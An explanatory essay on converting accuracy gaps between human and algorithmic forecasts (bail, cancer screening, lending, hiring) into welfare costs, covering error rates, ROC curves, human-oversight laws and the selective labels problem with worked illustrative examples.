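# Converting accuracy gaps between human and algorithmic decisions into welfare costs

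## What is being compared and what is being priced

Judges, doctors and employers make many decisions that depend on a forecast. A judge setting bail has to estimate whether a defendant will come back to court, a radiologist has to estimate whether a shadow on a mammogram is cancer, and a manager has to estimate which applicant will do the job well. Statistical models can make the same forecasts from recorded data, and researchers have compared human and statistical forecasts since the 1950s. The accuracy gap is the difference in error rates between human and algorithmic decisions on the same cases. A welfare cost, by contrast, is an amount of harm to people, measured in missed cancers, days in jail, crimes or lost wages.

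A common argument infers welfare losses directly from accuracy gaps. It holds that algorithms predict better than judges or doctors, so laws that keep judges or doctors in charge lead to lost liberty and lives. The bail version relies on a study of New York City by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018). *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarises the finding as follows: machine learning models can outperform judges at predicting failure to appear and can reduce incarceration and racial disparities at the same time. That is a strong result, but it comes from a simulation. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model and worked out whom it would have released, but no court used it to decide cases. Manchanda and her co-authors do not advocate replacing judges with algorithms. They want a person available for cases where the algorithm or its input data is wrong.

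Several steps separate the two halves of the argument. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk prediction in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) distinguish three questions about a tool, namely how well it predicts, whether it predicts better than an unaided judge, and what happens to decisions when a judge receives its output as advice and is free to ignore it. An answer to one does not settle the others. For example, a tool can predict better than judges but fail to improve decisions in court because judges override its recommendations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed results on the comparison with judges and, so far, "at most modest effects" of advice on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Even good answers to all three questions would not establish how bad each error is or what would happen if the legal rule were removed, which may be much less than a full handover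 to the algorithm.

A gap between "judges" and an algorithm is also an average over people who disagree with one another, some of whom may well do better than the algorithm. Manchanda and colleagues studied more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. On closely similar cases, two magistrates reached the same ruling only about 55% of the time, while a magistrate's own rulings on similar cases matched 76% of the time. The researchers also looked for rulings that no good simple model of a magistrate could reproduce, and these made up between 2% and 33% of each magistrate's cases. They checked a sample by hand and traced every one to an error in the records, a charge from outside the county, or a detail of the case that the data left out. Magistrates and the algorithm therefore have different information about the same defendants.

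Psychologists have long compared the accuracy of human and statistical predictions. Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about twenty studies in which clinicians and simple statistical rules forecast the same outcomes, and the clinicians almost never did better. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove and colleagues, pooled 136 such studies and found the statistical methods about 10% more accurate on average, with clinicians clearly ahead in only a small minority of studies. Neither work estimated the welfare cost of an error. Studies of college grades and psychiatric diagnosis both entered the average as differences in accuracy, regardless of how much harm the errors caused.

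### The vocabulary of error

To price an accuracy gap, we need to know more about the errors than which decision-maker is "more accurate". Suppose a clinic screens a hypothetical 1,000 women for breast cancer and 10 have it.

| Term | Meaning | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | The share of all cases in which the predicted outcome would occur | 10 women in 1,000, or 1% |
| False positive | Acting when action was not needed | The clinic calls a healthy woman back for a biopsy |
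| False negative | Failing to act when action was needed | The clinic sends a woman with cancer home with an all-clear |
| Sensitivity | Of the cases that need action, the share that get it | The radiologist calls back 8 of the 10 women with cancer: 80% |
| Specificity | Of the cases that need no action, the share that the decision-maker leaves alone | The radiologist clears 891 of the 990 healthy women: 90% |
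| Decision threshold | The level of predicted risk at which the decision changes from leaving alone to acting | The clinic calls back every woman whose predicted risk is above 2% |

The same terms apply to bail. A false positive is a detained defendant who would have caused no harm if released. A false negative is a released defendant who then commits pretrial misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest (studies differ on which they count).

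Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that turn out right, is a poor guide when the outcome is rare. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the example of a group of arrestees in which fewer than 5% reoffend, so a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95% of the time. In the clinic example, sending every woman home would be more accurate than the radiologist, even though it would miss every cancer. It would be right for 990 of 1,000 women, or 99%, while the radiologist is right for 899, or 89.9%.

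Sensitivity and specificity avoid that problem, but they depend on the threshold. If the clinic lowers the threshold, it finds more cancers but also alarms more healthy women; raising it has the opposite effect. The pair of error rates at a given threshold is called the operating point. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical. A radiologist who calls back many women and an algorithm with a high threshold can be equally good at telling sick from healthy and still make quite different errors, so part of an apparent gap in skill may be due to their different thresholds.

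Many studies avoid the choice by reporting the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a tool ranks a randomly chosen case with the outcome above a randomly chosen case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A systematic review cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found values from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial risk tools, so those tools clearly carry some information. But nobody can convert an AUC into a welfare cost without picking a threshold, because until then there are no errors to count. A threshold stated as a risk level also requires the tool to be calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the people it gives a 10% risk go on to have the outcome. Very few validation studies of these tools report calibration.

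### Three kinds of human-authority mandate

A human-authority mandate is a law or rule that requires a person to make or confirm a decision, rather than leaving it to an algorithm alone. These mandates differ in how much they require, and a mandate's welfare cost can come only from what it changes.

Some mandates require a person to make the decision. Under the Code of Virginia's *Use of artificial intelligence-based tool*, decisions on pretrial detention or release, sentencing and parole belong to "the judicial officer or other person charged with making such decision", and none may be made without a human decision-maker. A tool may still make a recommendation, which can be challenged. Federal bail law is older and does not mention software, but on its face it also leaves no room for an algorithm to issue a bail order by itself. Under the U.S. Code's *Release or detention of a defendant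 pending trial* (2024), "the judicial officer" "shall issue an order" when a defendant first appears. In medicine, California's AB 1979 similarly bars hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgment, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human*.

Other mandates, such as the European Union's AI Act for systems it classes as high-risk, require only that a person be able to override the output. Under paragraph 4(d) of the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people who oversee such a system must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. An employer would not breach this clause merely because its staff accepted every output, although another clause of the article requires that overseers be able to stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the machine. Article 14 is stricter for remote biometric identification, where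 nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

Article 14 does not yet apply, because the Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, postponed it. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and law enforcement. It will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI within products covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Any figure for what Article 14 costs is therefore a forecast.

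A weaker requirement is that a decision not rest on an algorithm alone. California adopted such a rule on 30 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947. Under the law, an employer "shall not rely solely on" an automated decision system for a disciplinary or termination decision (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). An employer who relies primarily on such a system must have a person corroborate the decision, for example from personnel files or witness interviews, and must discard the output if that person cannot. The law takes effect on 1 July 2027, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation.

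SB 947 covers only discipline and dismissal. A bill of the same name, which the governor vetoed in 2025, would also have covered hiring and promotion (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, 2026). Anyone who uses an accuracy gap from a hiring study to estimate the cost of SB 947 is therefore estimating the cost of a different law. SB 947 also requires an employer to have supporting evidence to fire a worker whom the system flags, but not to keep one. If this requirement has any effect, it should lead to fewer wrongful dismissals and more cases where the employer fails to act on real misconduct, a tradeoff that a single figure for "accuracy" would hide.

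### From a gap to a cost

The conversion is a series of multiplications. It starts with the number of cases, which the base rate splits into those that need action and those that do not. In the formula below, each gap is the human error rate minus the algorithm's.

Cost of the mandate = [(cases needing no action × gap in false-positive rate × cost of a false positive) + (cases needing action × gap in false-negative rate × cost of a false negative)] × share of the gap that the mandate keeps open

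In a hypothetical group of 10,000 defendants, 2,000 would commit pretrial misconduct if released. Judges detain 30% of the 8,000 harmless defendants and release 50% of the other 2,000, while the algorithm detains 25% and releases 45%. Each gap is five percentage points, so the judges' decisions lead to 400 more needless detentions and 100 more cases of misconduct. At $10,000 per needless detention and $20,000 per case of misconduct, these extra errors cost $6 million. If judges would still make most of the decisions without the mandate, and only a quarter of the gap would close, the mandate costs $1.5 million.

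The cost in the example falls to zero if the algorithm still detains 25% of the harmless defendants but releases 60% of those who would commit misconduct. It then prevents 400 needless detentions, worth $4 million, and adds 200 cases of misconduct, which also cost $4 million. Whether the judges or the algorithm did better depends entirely on the loss ratio, the cost of one false positive divided by the cost of one false negative, so more data on accuracy would not settle the question.

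The last term in the formula simplifies by assuming that the mandate preserves a fixed fraction of the gap, as if people overrode algorithms at random. If people override mainly when they know something that isn't in the record, the person and the algorithm together may do better than the algorithm alone. The term can then be negative, meaning that the mandate saves more than it costs.

Each of the four links can be wrong for a different reason. The number of cases is wrong if the people in the study are not the people the law covers, as with hiring studies and SB 947. Error rates become guesswork when there are selective labels, meaning that outcomes exist only for the cases the human decision let through. For example, nobody observes whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. Prices can be wrong because they leave out an omitted payoff, something the decision-maker rightly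 cares about but the algorithm's target does not include. The final adjustment is wrong when an analyst assumes that the algorithm would decide every case alone if there were no mandate. Because the links are multiplied together, their errors multiply too, so if each of the four is too high by a factor of two, the total is sixteen times too large.

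## From accuracy rates to numbers of errors

Error rates are percentages, but the formula for the cost of a mandate uses numbers of people. Consider an invented screening programme for 100,000 people, of whom 700 have cancer and 99,300 do not. The readers, who are radiologists, have a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 97%. An algorithm has 80% and 96% on the same scans. The readers' rates are realistic, since *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* reports a sensitivity of about 82% and a specificity of about 97% for breast screening with two readers.

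| | Readers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 525 | 560 |
| Cancers missed (false negatives) | 175 | 140 |
| Healthy people recalled (false positives) | 2,979 | 3,972 |
| Healthy people cleared | 96,321 | 95,328 |
| Accuracy | 96.8% | 95.9% |

The readers miss 25% of the 700 cancers and recall 3% of the 99,300 healthy people; the algorithm misses 20% and recalls 4%. So the algorithm misses 35 fewer cancers but makes 993 more false recalls, about 28 for each extra cancer it finds. It is less accurate than the readers because accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false recall as one error each. Ranking the two by accuracy therefore assumes a loss ratio of one. Whether 28 false recalls are worth one more cancer found depends on the loss ratio, which a later section discusses.

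The base rate enters through the formula for accuracy:

Accuracy = (base rate × sensitivity) + ((1 − base rate) × specificity)

At a base rate of 0.7%, specificity gets 99.3% of the weight in accuracy. The algorithm's sensitivity is five points higher than the readers' and its specificity is one point lower, so it is more accurate than they are only where more than one person in six has cancer. Accuracy also doesn't determine how many errors of each type there are. An accuracy of 96.8% in this population means roughly 3,150 errors, of which anywhere from 0 to 700 could be missed cancers.

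Some researchers instead use balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. This reverses the ranking, with 88% for the algorithm and 86% for the readers. But one percentage point of sensitivity here represents 7 people, and one of specificity represents 993, so weighting the two equally is also a judgement about costs. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) write in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that sensitivity and specificity are almost never equally important in medicine.

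### ROC curves and operating points

The algorithm's 80% and 96% apply at one threshold. As the programme lowers the threshold on the algorithm's scores, it goes from recalling nobody to recalling everybody. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the operating point at each threshold, with the false positive rate (100% minus specificity) on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical axis. A worthless score produces a straight diagonal line, because lowering the threshold adds people with and without cancer at the same rate. A good score produces a curve that rises steeply at first, because people with cancer are over-represented among the highest scores.

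The AUC, the ranking probability described earlier, is the area under this curve. Two programmes could run the same algorithm with the same AUC but at different thresholds, and one could recall 1,000 healthy people while the other recalls 10,000.

The AUC also stays the same when the outcome becomes rarer, because each axis of the ROC curve shows a share of either the sick or the healthy. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) gives rough figures for a model with an AUC of 0.70. When half of all people have the outcome, about 70% of those the model flags have it. That share falls to about 25% at a base rate of 10%, and to about 10% at a base rate of 3%.

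### Comparisons that need no price

An algorithm that makes fewer errors of both kinds than the readers is better, whatever the welfare cost of each error. The algorithm in the example makes more false recalls than the readers, but its threshold is adjustable, so the programme can hold one error fixed and compare the other. It would raise the threshold until the algorithm recalled 2,979 healthy people, the same number as the readers, and then count the missed cancers. If the algorithm missed 160, it would find 15 more cancers than the readers with no extra false recalls, and the programme could prefer it without estimating the welfare cost of a missed cancer. If it missed 190, the readers would be better than the algorithm at that threshold, although someone who gave enough weight to finding cancers might still prefer the algorithm at its original threshold.

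The two pairs of rates are not enough to determine which of these is true. Raising the threshold cannot find more cancers, so the algorithm would miss at least 140. The programme could also reach 2,979 by ignoring a random quarter of the algorithm's recalls, which would cut its sensitivity from 80% to 60% and leave 280 cancers missed. A sensibly adjusted algorithm would therefore miss between 140 and 280, and the readers' 175 lies inside that range. A study would have to report the algorithm's sensitivity at the readers' specificity, or publish the whole curve, to show which is better. If the readers' point lies below the curve, the algorithm can find more cancers than they do at the same specificity.

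Researchers can also fix the total number of people recalled. Each extra cancer found then replaces one healthy person among those recalled, so both kinds of error fall. Bail studies do this when they compare judges with an algorithm at the same release rate.

These tests can mislead when the human point on the chart is an average of several people. For example, one of two equally skilled readers might recall 2% of healthy people and find 60% of cancers, while the other recalls 20% and finds 93%. On average, they recall 11% of healthy people and find 76.5% of cancers. But ROC curves bend, and on a typical curve through those two points, a reader who recalled 11% of healthy people would find about 86% of cancers. The average therefore understates the skill of both readers.

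Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, cite a review in which at least 70% of publications comparing people with medical AI used such averages. They reanalysed several well-known studies by fitting a single curve through the individual readers, a standard technique for pooling diagnostic tests. In a skin cancer study with 22 dermatologists, the averaged point was below the algorithm's curve, but only 4 dermatologists were worse than that point. The area under the dermatologists' fitted curve was 0.97, against 0.94 for the algorithm. The 0.97 is approximate because Oakden-Rayner and Palmer read most of their data off published charts by eye, and because a fitted curve includes thresholds that no dermatologist used. Even so, the shape of the curve means that published accuracy gaps based on such averages are too favourable to the algorithm.

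Even in a fair comparison, the system that does better at one operating point may do worse at another, because ROC curves can cross. The table shows two invented systems, A and B, in the same population of 100,000.

| Healthy people recalled | Cancers A misses | Cancers B misses |
|---|---|---|
| 993 (1%) | 280 | 420 |
| 6,951 (7%) | 187 | 187 |
| 9,930 (10%) | 140 | 70 |

A is better for a programme that can accept only a few false recalls, and B is better for one that can accept many. If we join the points with straight lines, the AUC is 0.88 for A and 0.92 for B. A programme that chose by AUC would therefore buy B, and if it recalled only 1% of healthy people, it would miss 140 more cancers than with A. More than nine-tenths of the area under each curve comes from thresholds that recall over 10% of healthy people, which are irrelevant to such a programme. Curves often cross when researchers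 compare several classifiers, according to *Forks Over Knives* (2020), a paper on criminal risk assessment tools, which cites the statistician David Hand on this point.

### Enriched samples and shifting base rates

A study of 1,000 ordinary scans from this programme would include only about 7 cancers, too few to measure sensitivity, so researchers often enrich the sample by adding extra positive cases. Suppose they test the readers and the algorithm on 500 people with cancer and 500 without, and the error rates stay the same. The readers miss 125 cancers and recall 15 healthy people, while the algorithm misses 100 and recalls 20. The algorithm is now more accurate, at 88% compared with 86%. It finds 25 more cancers with 5 more false recalls, whereas in the real programme it makes 28 more false recalls for each extra cancer it finds.

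Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) point out in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* that comparing accuracy on samples with different base rates is generally not meaningful, and that developers deliberately train many medical scoring systems on more balanced samples than doctors see in practice. If the real base rate is known, weighting the people in the study corrects for the difference. Each sick person's weight is the real base rate divided by the study's, here 0.7% / 50% = 0.014. Each healthy person's weight is the real share of healthy people divided by the study's, here 99.3% / 50% = 1.986. With these weights, the readers' 125 missed cancers become 1.75 per 1,000 people and their 15 false recalls become 29.8 per 1,000, which are the original 175 and 2,979 per 100,000.

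The algorithm's scores need a similar correction. A predicted risk of 50% from a model trained on the half-and-half sample corresponds to a risk of 0.7% in the programme, so a threshold copied from the study would be far off.

Reweighting assumes that the sick people in the study resemble sick people elsewhere, and likewise for the healthy. A sample with too many large, obvious tumours breaks this assumption, and no adjustment for the base rate can fix it. Readers may also behave differently when they know that half the scans in a test show cancer.

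The same problem arises when an algorithm is used in a different place. If 1,400 people in 100,000 have cancer rather than 700, the algorithm in the example misses 70 fewer cancers than the readers and makes 986 more false recalls, or 14 for each extra cancer found. If only 140 have cancer, it misses 7 fewer and makes 999 more false recalls, or 143 for each extra cancer found. *Multi Cancer Early Detection by Using Circulating Tumor DNA* has a similar table for a blood test with 30% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Among 100,000 people, the test produces about 1,000 false positives whichever cancer it is used to detect, but it finds 420 colorectal cancers and only 14 oesophageal ones.

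Predicting violent crime for bail decisions poses a similar problem, since violent crime is much rarer than pretrial misconduct in general. Pollanen examined COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, using records of 4,743 people from Broward County, Florida. COMPAS flagged 39.6% of those whom police later arrested for a violent offence and 9.2% of the others, a ratio of 4.3. Multiplying the odds of such an arrest by this ratio gives the odds that a flag is correct. In Broward County, where the base rate was 17.3%, 47% of flags were correct.

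But Broward's figure covers more than arrests for violent felonies before trial, which happen in 2–5% of cases in most places. At a base rate of 3%, about 12% of the same tool's flags would be correct, so it would flag about seven people who would not be arrested for each one who would. For half of the flags to be correct, the tool would have to flag people who would be arrested at 32 or more times the rate of people who would not. Pollanen puts this ratio at 2 to 6 for existing tools. The 12% is a projection from one county and assumes that both flagging rates would be the same elsewhere.

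A relative reduction hides the base rate. The algorithm in the screening example misses 20% fewer cancers than the readers, whether that means 70 people, 35 or 7. It also makes a third more false recalls. That is 28 extra false recalls for each additional cancer detected, although the percentages make the trade look almost even. In a real study, *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, a second reader was associated with 41% fewer interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between a negative screening and the next one due. The difference was 16 cancers against 27 among 28,636 women, and it could have been due to chance.

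### Why accuracy and AUC are poor guides to decisions

In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) argue that we should judge a classifier by the consequences of the decisions made with it. They give a false positive a cost of *c* and a false negative a cost of 1 − *c*, where *c* is between 0 and 1, and calculate the average cost per case. When *c* is one half, accuracy equals one minus twice the average cost, so accuracy is the right measure only when the two errors are equally bad. They note that using it in criminal sentencing would treat wrongful imprisonment as no worse than wrongful release.

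Flores and colleagues base their argument about AUC on a 2009 result by Hand. For a calibrated model, AUC also reflects an average cost, but it averages over many values of *c*, which are the model's own risk scores. If a model gives most patients a risk near 1%, its AUC mostly reflects decisions in which *c* is near 1%, where a missed case is about 99 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio comes from how common the disease is and how the model's scores are distributed, rather than from a judgment of how bad the errors are. They accept AUC when a limited resource, such as intensive care beds, forces a choice among patients and the number available varies, but they think most decisions are not like this.

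Their alternative is to average the cost only over values of *c* that experts consider plausible. They tried it on models that predict breast cancer, which doctors can use to decide who should take the preventive drug tamoxifen. Recommended risk thresholds for the drug range from 1.66% to 3%. A model tuned to a 2% threshold had an AUC of 0.591, below the 0.606 of the best alternative, and its cost averaged over all thresholds was the highest of any model. But within the recommended range, its average cost was about 18% lower than that of the other models. The researchers picked this one dataset as an illustration, so it is evidence that the ranking can reverse but not that it often does.

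Flores and colleagues also used a language model to record which measures were reported in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Among papers with yes-or-no classifiers, accuracy appeared in 55.8% at ICML, a general machine learning conference, and 61.3% at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability. AUC appeared in 78.8% at CHIL, a health conference. Measures that average costs over many thresholds appeared in fewer than 15%. People checked the model's readings of only a handful of papers, so the percentages are approximate, but a few misread papers could not explain why accuracy and AUC appeared so much more often.

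Van Calster and colleagues are less critical of AUC (also called AUROC). They see "no grounds to call AUROC misleading", because it measures how well a model ranks people and was never meant to include costs. They recommend reporting it with a calibration check, a chart of the predicted risks and a measure of clinical usefulness that weights false positives by their harm. But they agree with Flores and colleagues for the purpose of counting errors, because they hold that no value of AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful.

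They criticise accuracy much more harshly, because a model with wrong probabilities can score higher than one with correct probabilities. They demonstrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. In a sample of 894 women, 23% more tumours were malignant than the model predicted. At the usual threshold of 10%, it missed 20 of 434 cancers and flagged 164 of 460 benign tumours, an accuracy of 79%. When the researchers corrected the probabilities, the model caught more cancers, but its accuracy fell because it also flagged more benign tumours. The version published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), extends the warning to every measure based on counts of right and wrong classifications, except when the threshold is 50% or equals the base rate.

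Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) showed that a model can keep good discrimination or calibration after doctors start using it and still make patients worse off. They call this a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy. If a model predicts that a patient will do badly and the doctor therefore withholds treatment, the patient may do badly because of that decision. The prediction will then look correct in the records, and nobody will observe how the patient would have done with treatment.

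## Outcomes that nobody observes

Bail records have the same gap as the records of patients whose doctors withheld treatment. The court learns whether a released defendant returned to court and whether police arrested him again, but not what a detained defendant would have done. This is the selective labels problem mentioned earlier. A label is the recorded outcome that a model is trained to predict, and the judge's decision determines which defendants have one.

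When a judge and an algorithm disagree about detaining someone, court records show which of them was right only if the judge released that person. If the judge detained someone the algorithm would have released, nobody observes what that person would have done if released. Researchers therefore cannot score the algorithm on these detainees, although any reduction in needless detention has to come from releasing them. They cannot fully score the judges either, because court records do not show which detentions were false positives.

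Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues gave the problem its name in machine learning with *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), which uses bail as its main example. Medical researchers have known about a closely related problem for longer. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart attacks from electrocardiograms, traces it to work on "verification bias" by Begg and Greenes in 1983. If doctors send only some patients for a definitive test, those patients are not typical, so a study of them alone can misjudge the accuracy of an earlier test. Economists have worked on selectively observed data since at least the 1970s.

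The same gap appears wherever a decision determines who has an outcome:

| Decision | Who has a recorded outcome | Human error that stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Bail | Defendants whom the judge released | Detaining someone who would have caused no harm |
| Lending | Applicants who received a loan | Refusing someone who would have repaid |
| Medical testing | Patients whom the doctor tested | Not testing someone who has the disease |
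| Hiring | Applicants whom the employer hired | Rejecting someone who would have done the job well |

The hidden errors in bail decisions are false positives, while in medical testing they are false negatives. Some of the medical errors are discovered later, for example when an untested patient returns with a heart attack. But no later event shows that a defendant jailed until trial could have been safely released.

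### Swapping 500 defendants

Suppose judges release 8,000 of 10,000 defendants, and 1,200 of those 8,000 (15%) commit pretrial misconduct. An algorithm that also releases 8,000 people would detain 500 defendants whom the judges released and free 500 whom the judges detained. Of the 500 it would newly detain, 200 committed misconduct, so detaining them would have prevented 200 cases. The 500 it would newly free have no recorded outcome, and the net effect on misconduct depends on what they would have done if released.

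| Assumption about the 500 newly freed | Cases of misconduct among them | Change from the swap |
|---|---|---|
| None would commit misconduct | 0 | 200 fewer |
| Same rate as the average released defendant (15%) | 75 | 125 fewer |
| Twice that rate (30%) | 150 | 50 fewer |
| Same rate as the 500 newly detained (40%) | 200 | No change |
| Three times the average rate (45%) | 225 | 25 more |
| All would commit misconduct | 500 | 300 more |

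The records show that the judges released some high-risk people, since 40% of the newly detained group committed misconduct. But if the judges detained the other 500 for good reasons that the data don't include, more than 40% of those people could commit misconduct if released, and the swap would then increase misconduct.

Without any assumptions, the change lies between 200 fewer cases and 300 more. These figures are the lowest and highest values that the data allow when some outcomes are missing. They are called worst-case bounds, or Manski bounds after the economist Charles Manski. The width of the range does not depend on sample size, so a study of ten million defendants in the same proportions would leave the direction of the effect just as uncertain.

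The range is also wide in dollars. Because the release rate is fixed, releasing one more person who commits misconduct means needlessly detaining one more who would not. At the earlier illustrative prices of $10,000 per needless detention and $20,000 per case of misconduct, the swap could save as much as $6 million or cost as much as $9 million. An analyst who assumed the 15% rate would report a saving of $3.75 million.

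The judges also detained 1,500 people whom the algorithm would detain too. Their outcomes are just as unknown, but they don't affect the comparison. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024) built a method on this observation in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*. In the example, comparing only the cases where the two disagree shows that the algorithm makes between 400 fewer errors than the judges and 600 more, counting both types equally. The more obvious approach, finding the bounds for each decision-maker separately and subtracting, gives a much wider range. The judges make between 1,200 and 3,200 errors in total and the algorithm makes between 1,300 and 3,300, so the difference could be anything from 1,900 fewer errors to 2,100 more. But those extremes treat the 1,500 as harmless when the judges detain them and dangerous when the algorithm does, or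 the reverse, which is impossible because they are the same people.

Guerdan and colleagues found that the narrower range sometimes settles a comparison that the wider one leaves open. It does not settle this one, because all 500 newly freed defendants are cases of disagreement.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

Researchers often get a single answer by imputation, filling in the missing outcomes from cases where the outcome is known. The crudest version assigns all 500 the average rate of 15%. In a more careful version, the analyst finds released defendants with the same age, charge and criminal history as each detained one, and uses their rate. If 10% of these similar defendants committed misconduct, the analyst would fill in 50 cases of misconduct, and the swap would appear to prevent 150.

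This works if the judges' reasons for detaining one of two similar-looking defendants had nothing to do with risk. For example, the jail might have been full on one day but not the next. Statisticians then call the outcomes "missing at random", which means that among people with the same recorded variables, the decision to detain gives no information about what a person would have done if released.

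Giving the algorithm every variable in the court file does not make this assumption true. Suppose 1,000 defendants have identical records. Judges release 800 of them, and 80 commit misconduct, so a model gives everyone with that record a 10% risk. The judges detained the other 200 because of things they heard in court, such as a relative's account of recent threats, and 60% of those 200 would have committed misconduct. The true risk for the whole group is then

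10% + (20% detained × 50 percentage points) = 20%

The 20% risk is twice the model's estimate, which reflects only how people with this record behave when a judge has chosen to release them. Even 20% is too low for deciding whether to follow the algorithm, because the people it would newly free are the 200 with a 60% risk.

Unrecorded information can also bias the estimate in the other direction. Judges may react to a defendant's manner or appearance and detain people who are safer than their records suggest. Imputation then understates the benefit of freeing them.

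The Harris County study by Manchanda and colleagues has evidence both for and against imputing unobserved outcomes. Magistrates often disagreed over similar cases, which suggests that release depends partly on who decides and makes imputation more plausible. But some of their unusual rulings depended on details missing from the data, and imputation would ignore those details.

Researchers who drop the assumption that outcomes are missing at random usually get a range instead of a number. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study which combinations of accuracy and fairness an algorithm could achieve across two groups of people. The data determine these combinations if outcomes are missing at random, but otherwise only narrow them down. The researchers warn that accuracy figures based on observed outcomes alone could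 mislead regulators judging whether a system has the appropriate level of accuracy that the EU AI Act requires.

A range can still be enough to make a decision. Liu and colleagues show how to test, for some measures of accuracy and fairness, whether an existing algorithm could be among the best available. If it could not, they can construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. The result is mathematical, and they have not yet published an application to real decisions.

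### Sensitivity analysis

A researcher can use a sensitivity analysis to find how much unrecorded information would have to matter to change the conclusion, rather than assuming that it doesn't matter or assuming nothing about it. In the swap, the algorithm stops preventing misconduct when the newly freed defendants are about 2.7 times as risky as the average released defendant (40% / 15%). If the similar released defendants had a rate of 10%, the ratio would have to reach four. Readers can then decide whether such a ratio is plausible, which is easier than deciding whether judges know nothing beyond the file. Kleinberg and colleagues did a version of this analysis in their New York study by varying how much more often detained defendants would miss court than released ones.

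Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, turned this practice into a general method. Unobserved confounding is unrecorded information that affects both the decision and the outcome. For each combination of recorded characteristics, they take the rate of misconduct among released defendants and assume that the unknown rate among detained defendants differs from it by no more than a limit the researcher chooses. A limit of zero assumes that no unrecorded information matters, and the result is a single number. With no limit, the result is the worst-case bounds. Limits in between give ranges that widen as the limit loosens.

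The limit may come from knowledge of the field or from other data. A lender may not know whether a rejected applicant would have repaid a mortgage, but may know whether she later defaulted on a credit card. The credit card data help only if defaults are as informative about rejected applicants as about accepted ones, which the lender cannot check without the missing outcomes. The limit may also come from the random assignment of cases to strict and lenient judges, which the next section covers.

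Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to 372,346 personal loan applications made to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia between 2017 and 2019. Only about a third led to a loan, so the bank had no repayment record for the rest. The researchers tested a credit score that predicts default within five months. If no unrecorded information matters, the score has an AUC of 0.637. If applicants without a loan could be up to 1.5 times as likely to default as similar borrowers, the AUC could be anywhere from 0.575 to 0.705. That range is wider than the gap between the worst and best AUCs of the six pretrial risk tools mentioned earlier (0.64 and 0.73).

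The assumption also affects who would get credit. The researchers built another score that allows applicants without a loan to be up to twice as likely to default. If the bank lent only to the safest third of applicants, switching from the ordinary score to this one would change the decision on 10.1% of all applications.

Other findings were less sensitive to assumptions about unobserved outcomes. Among applications that led to a loan, the ordinary score's average squared error was 24% larger for people with below-median incomes than for those above. This difference would disappear across all applications only if those without a loan were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar ones with a loan.

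All these results assume that applicants without a loan were no safer than similar borrowers. But some had turned down the bank's offer, perhaps because a competitor offered a better one, and they may well have been safer. Allowing for this could only widen the ranges. The method makes such assumptions explicit, but the data cannot show which limit is right.

### Cases that experts always decide the same way

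Imputation also requires released defendants who resemble the detained ones, and some detained defendants have no counterpart. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder or for violating a domestic violence protective order may be ineligible for bail. If judges detain everyone with a certain record, the data contain no outcomes for that record, even if the judges had no information that the algorithm lacked. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) points out that standard corrections for unrepresentative samples fail here because they require every type of case to have some chance of a recorded outcome. A model can still produce risk scores for these defendants, but only by extrapolating from defendants unlike them.

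They propose using the experts' agreement in place of the missing outcome. They train a model to predict the human decision, which is known for every case. Where the model gives a chance below 5% that an expert would make the decision that reveals the outcome, they enter the experts' prediction as if it were the outcome. In bail data, a defendant whom practically every judge would detain counts as someone who would have committed misconduct. They then train the final model on these entries and on the real outcomes observed in other cases.

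De-Arteaga and colleagues tested this on calls to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide which reports to investigate, and the outcome is whether the authorities remove the child from home within two years. The data cover 47,305 children, but they show the outcome only for reports that the workers chose to investigate. On the real data, adding the experts' judgments did not change overall accuracy, probably because there were few reports that workers would almost certainly have dismissed.

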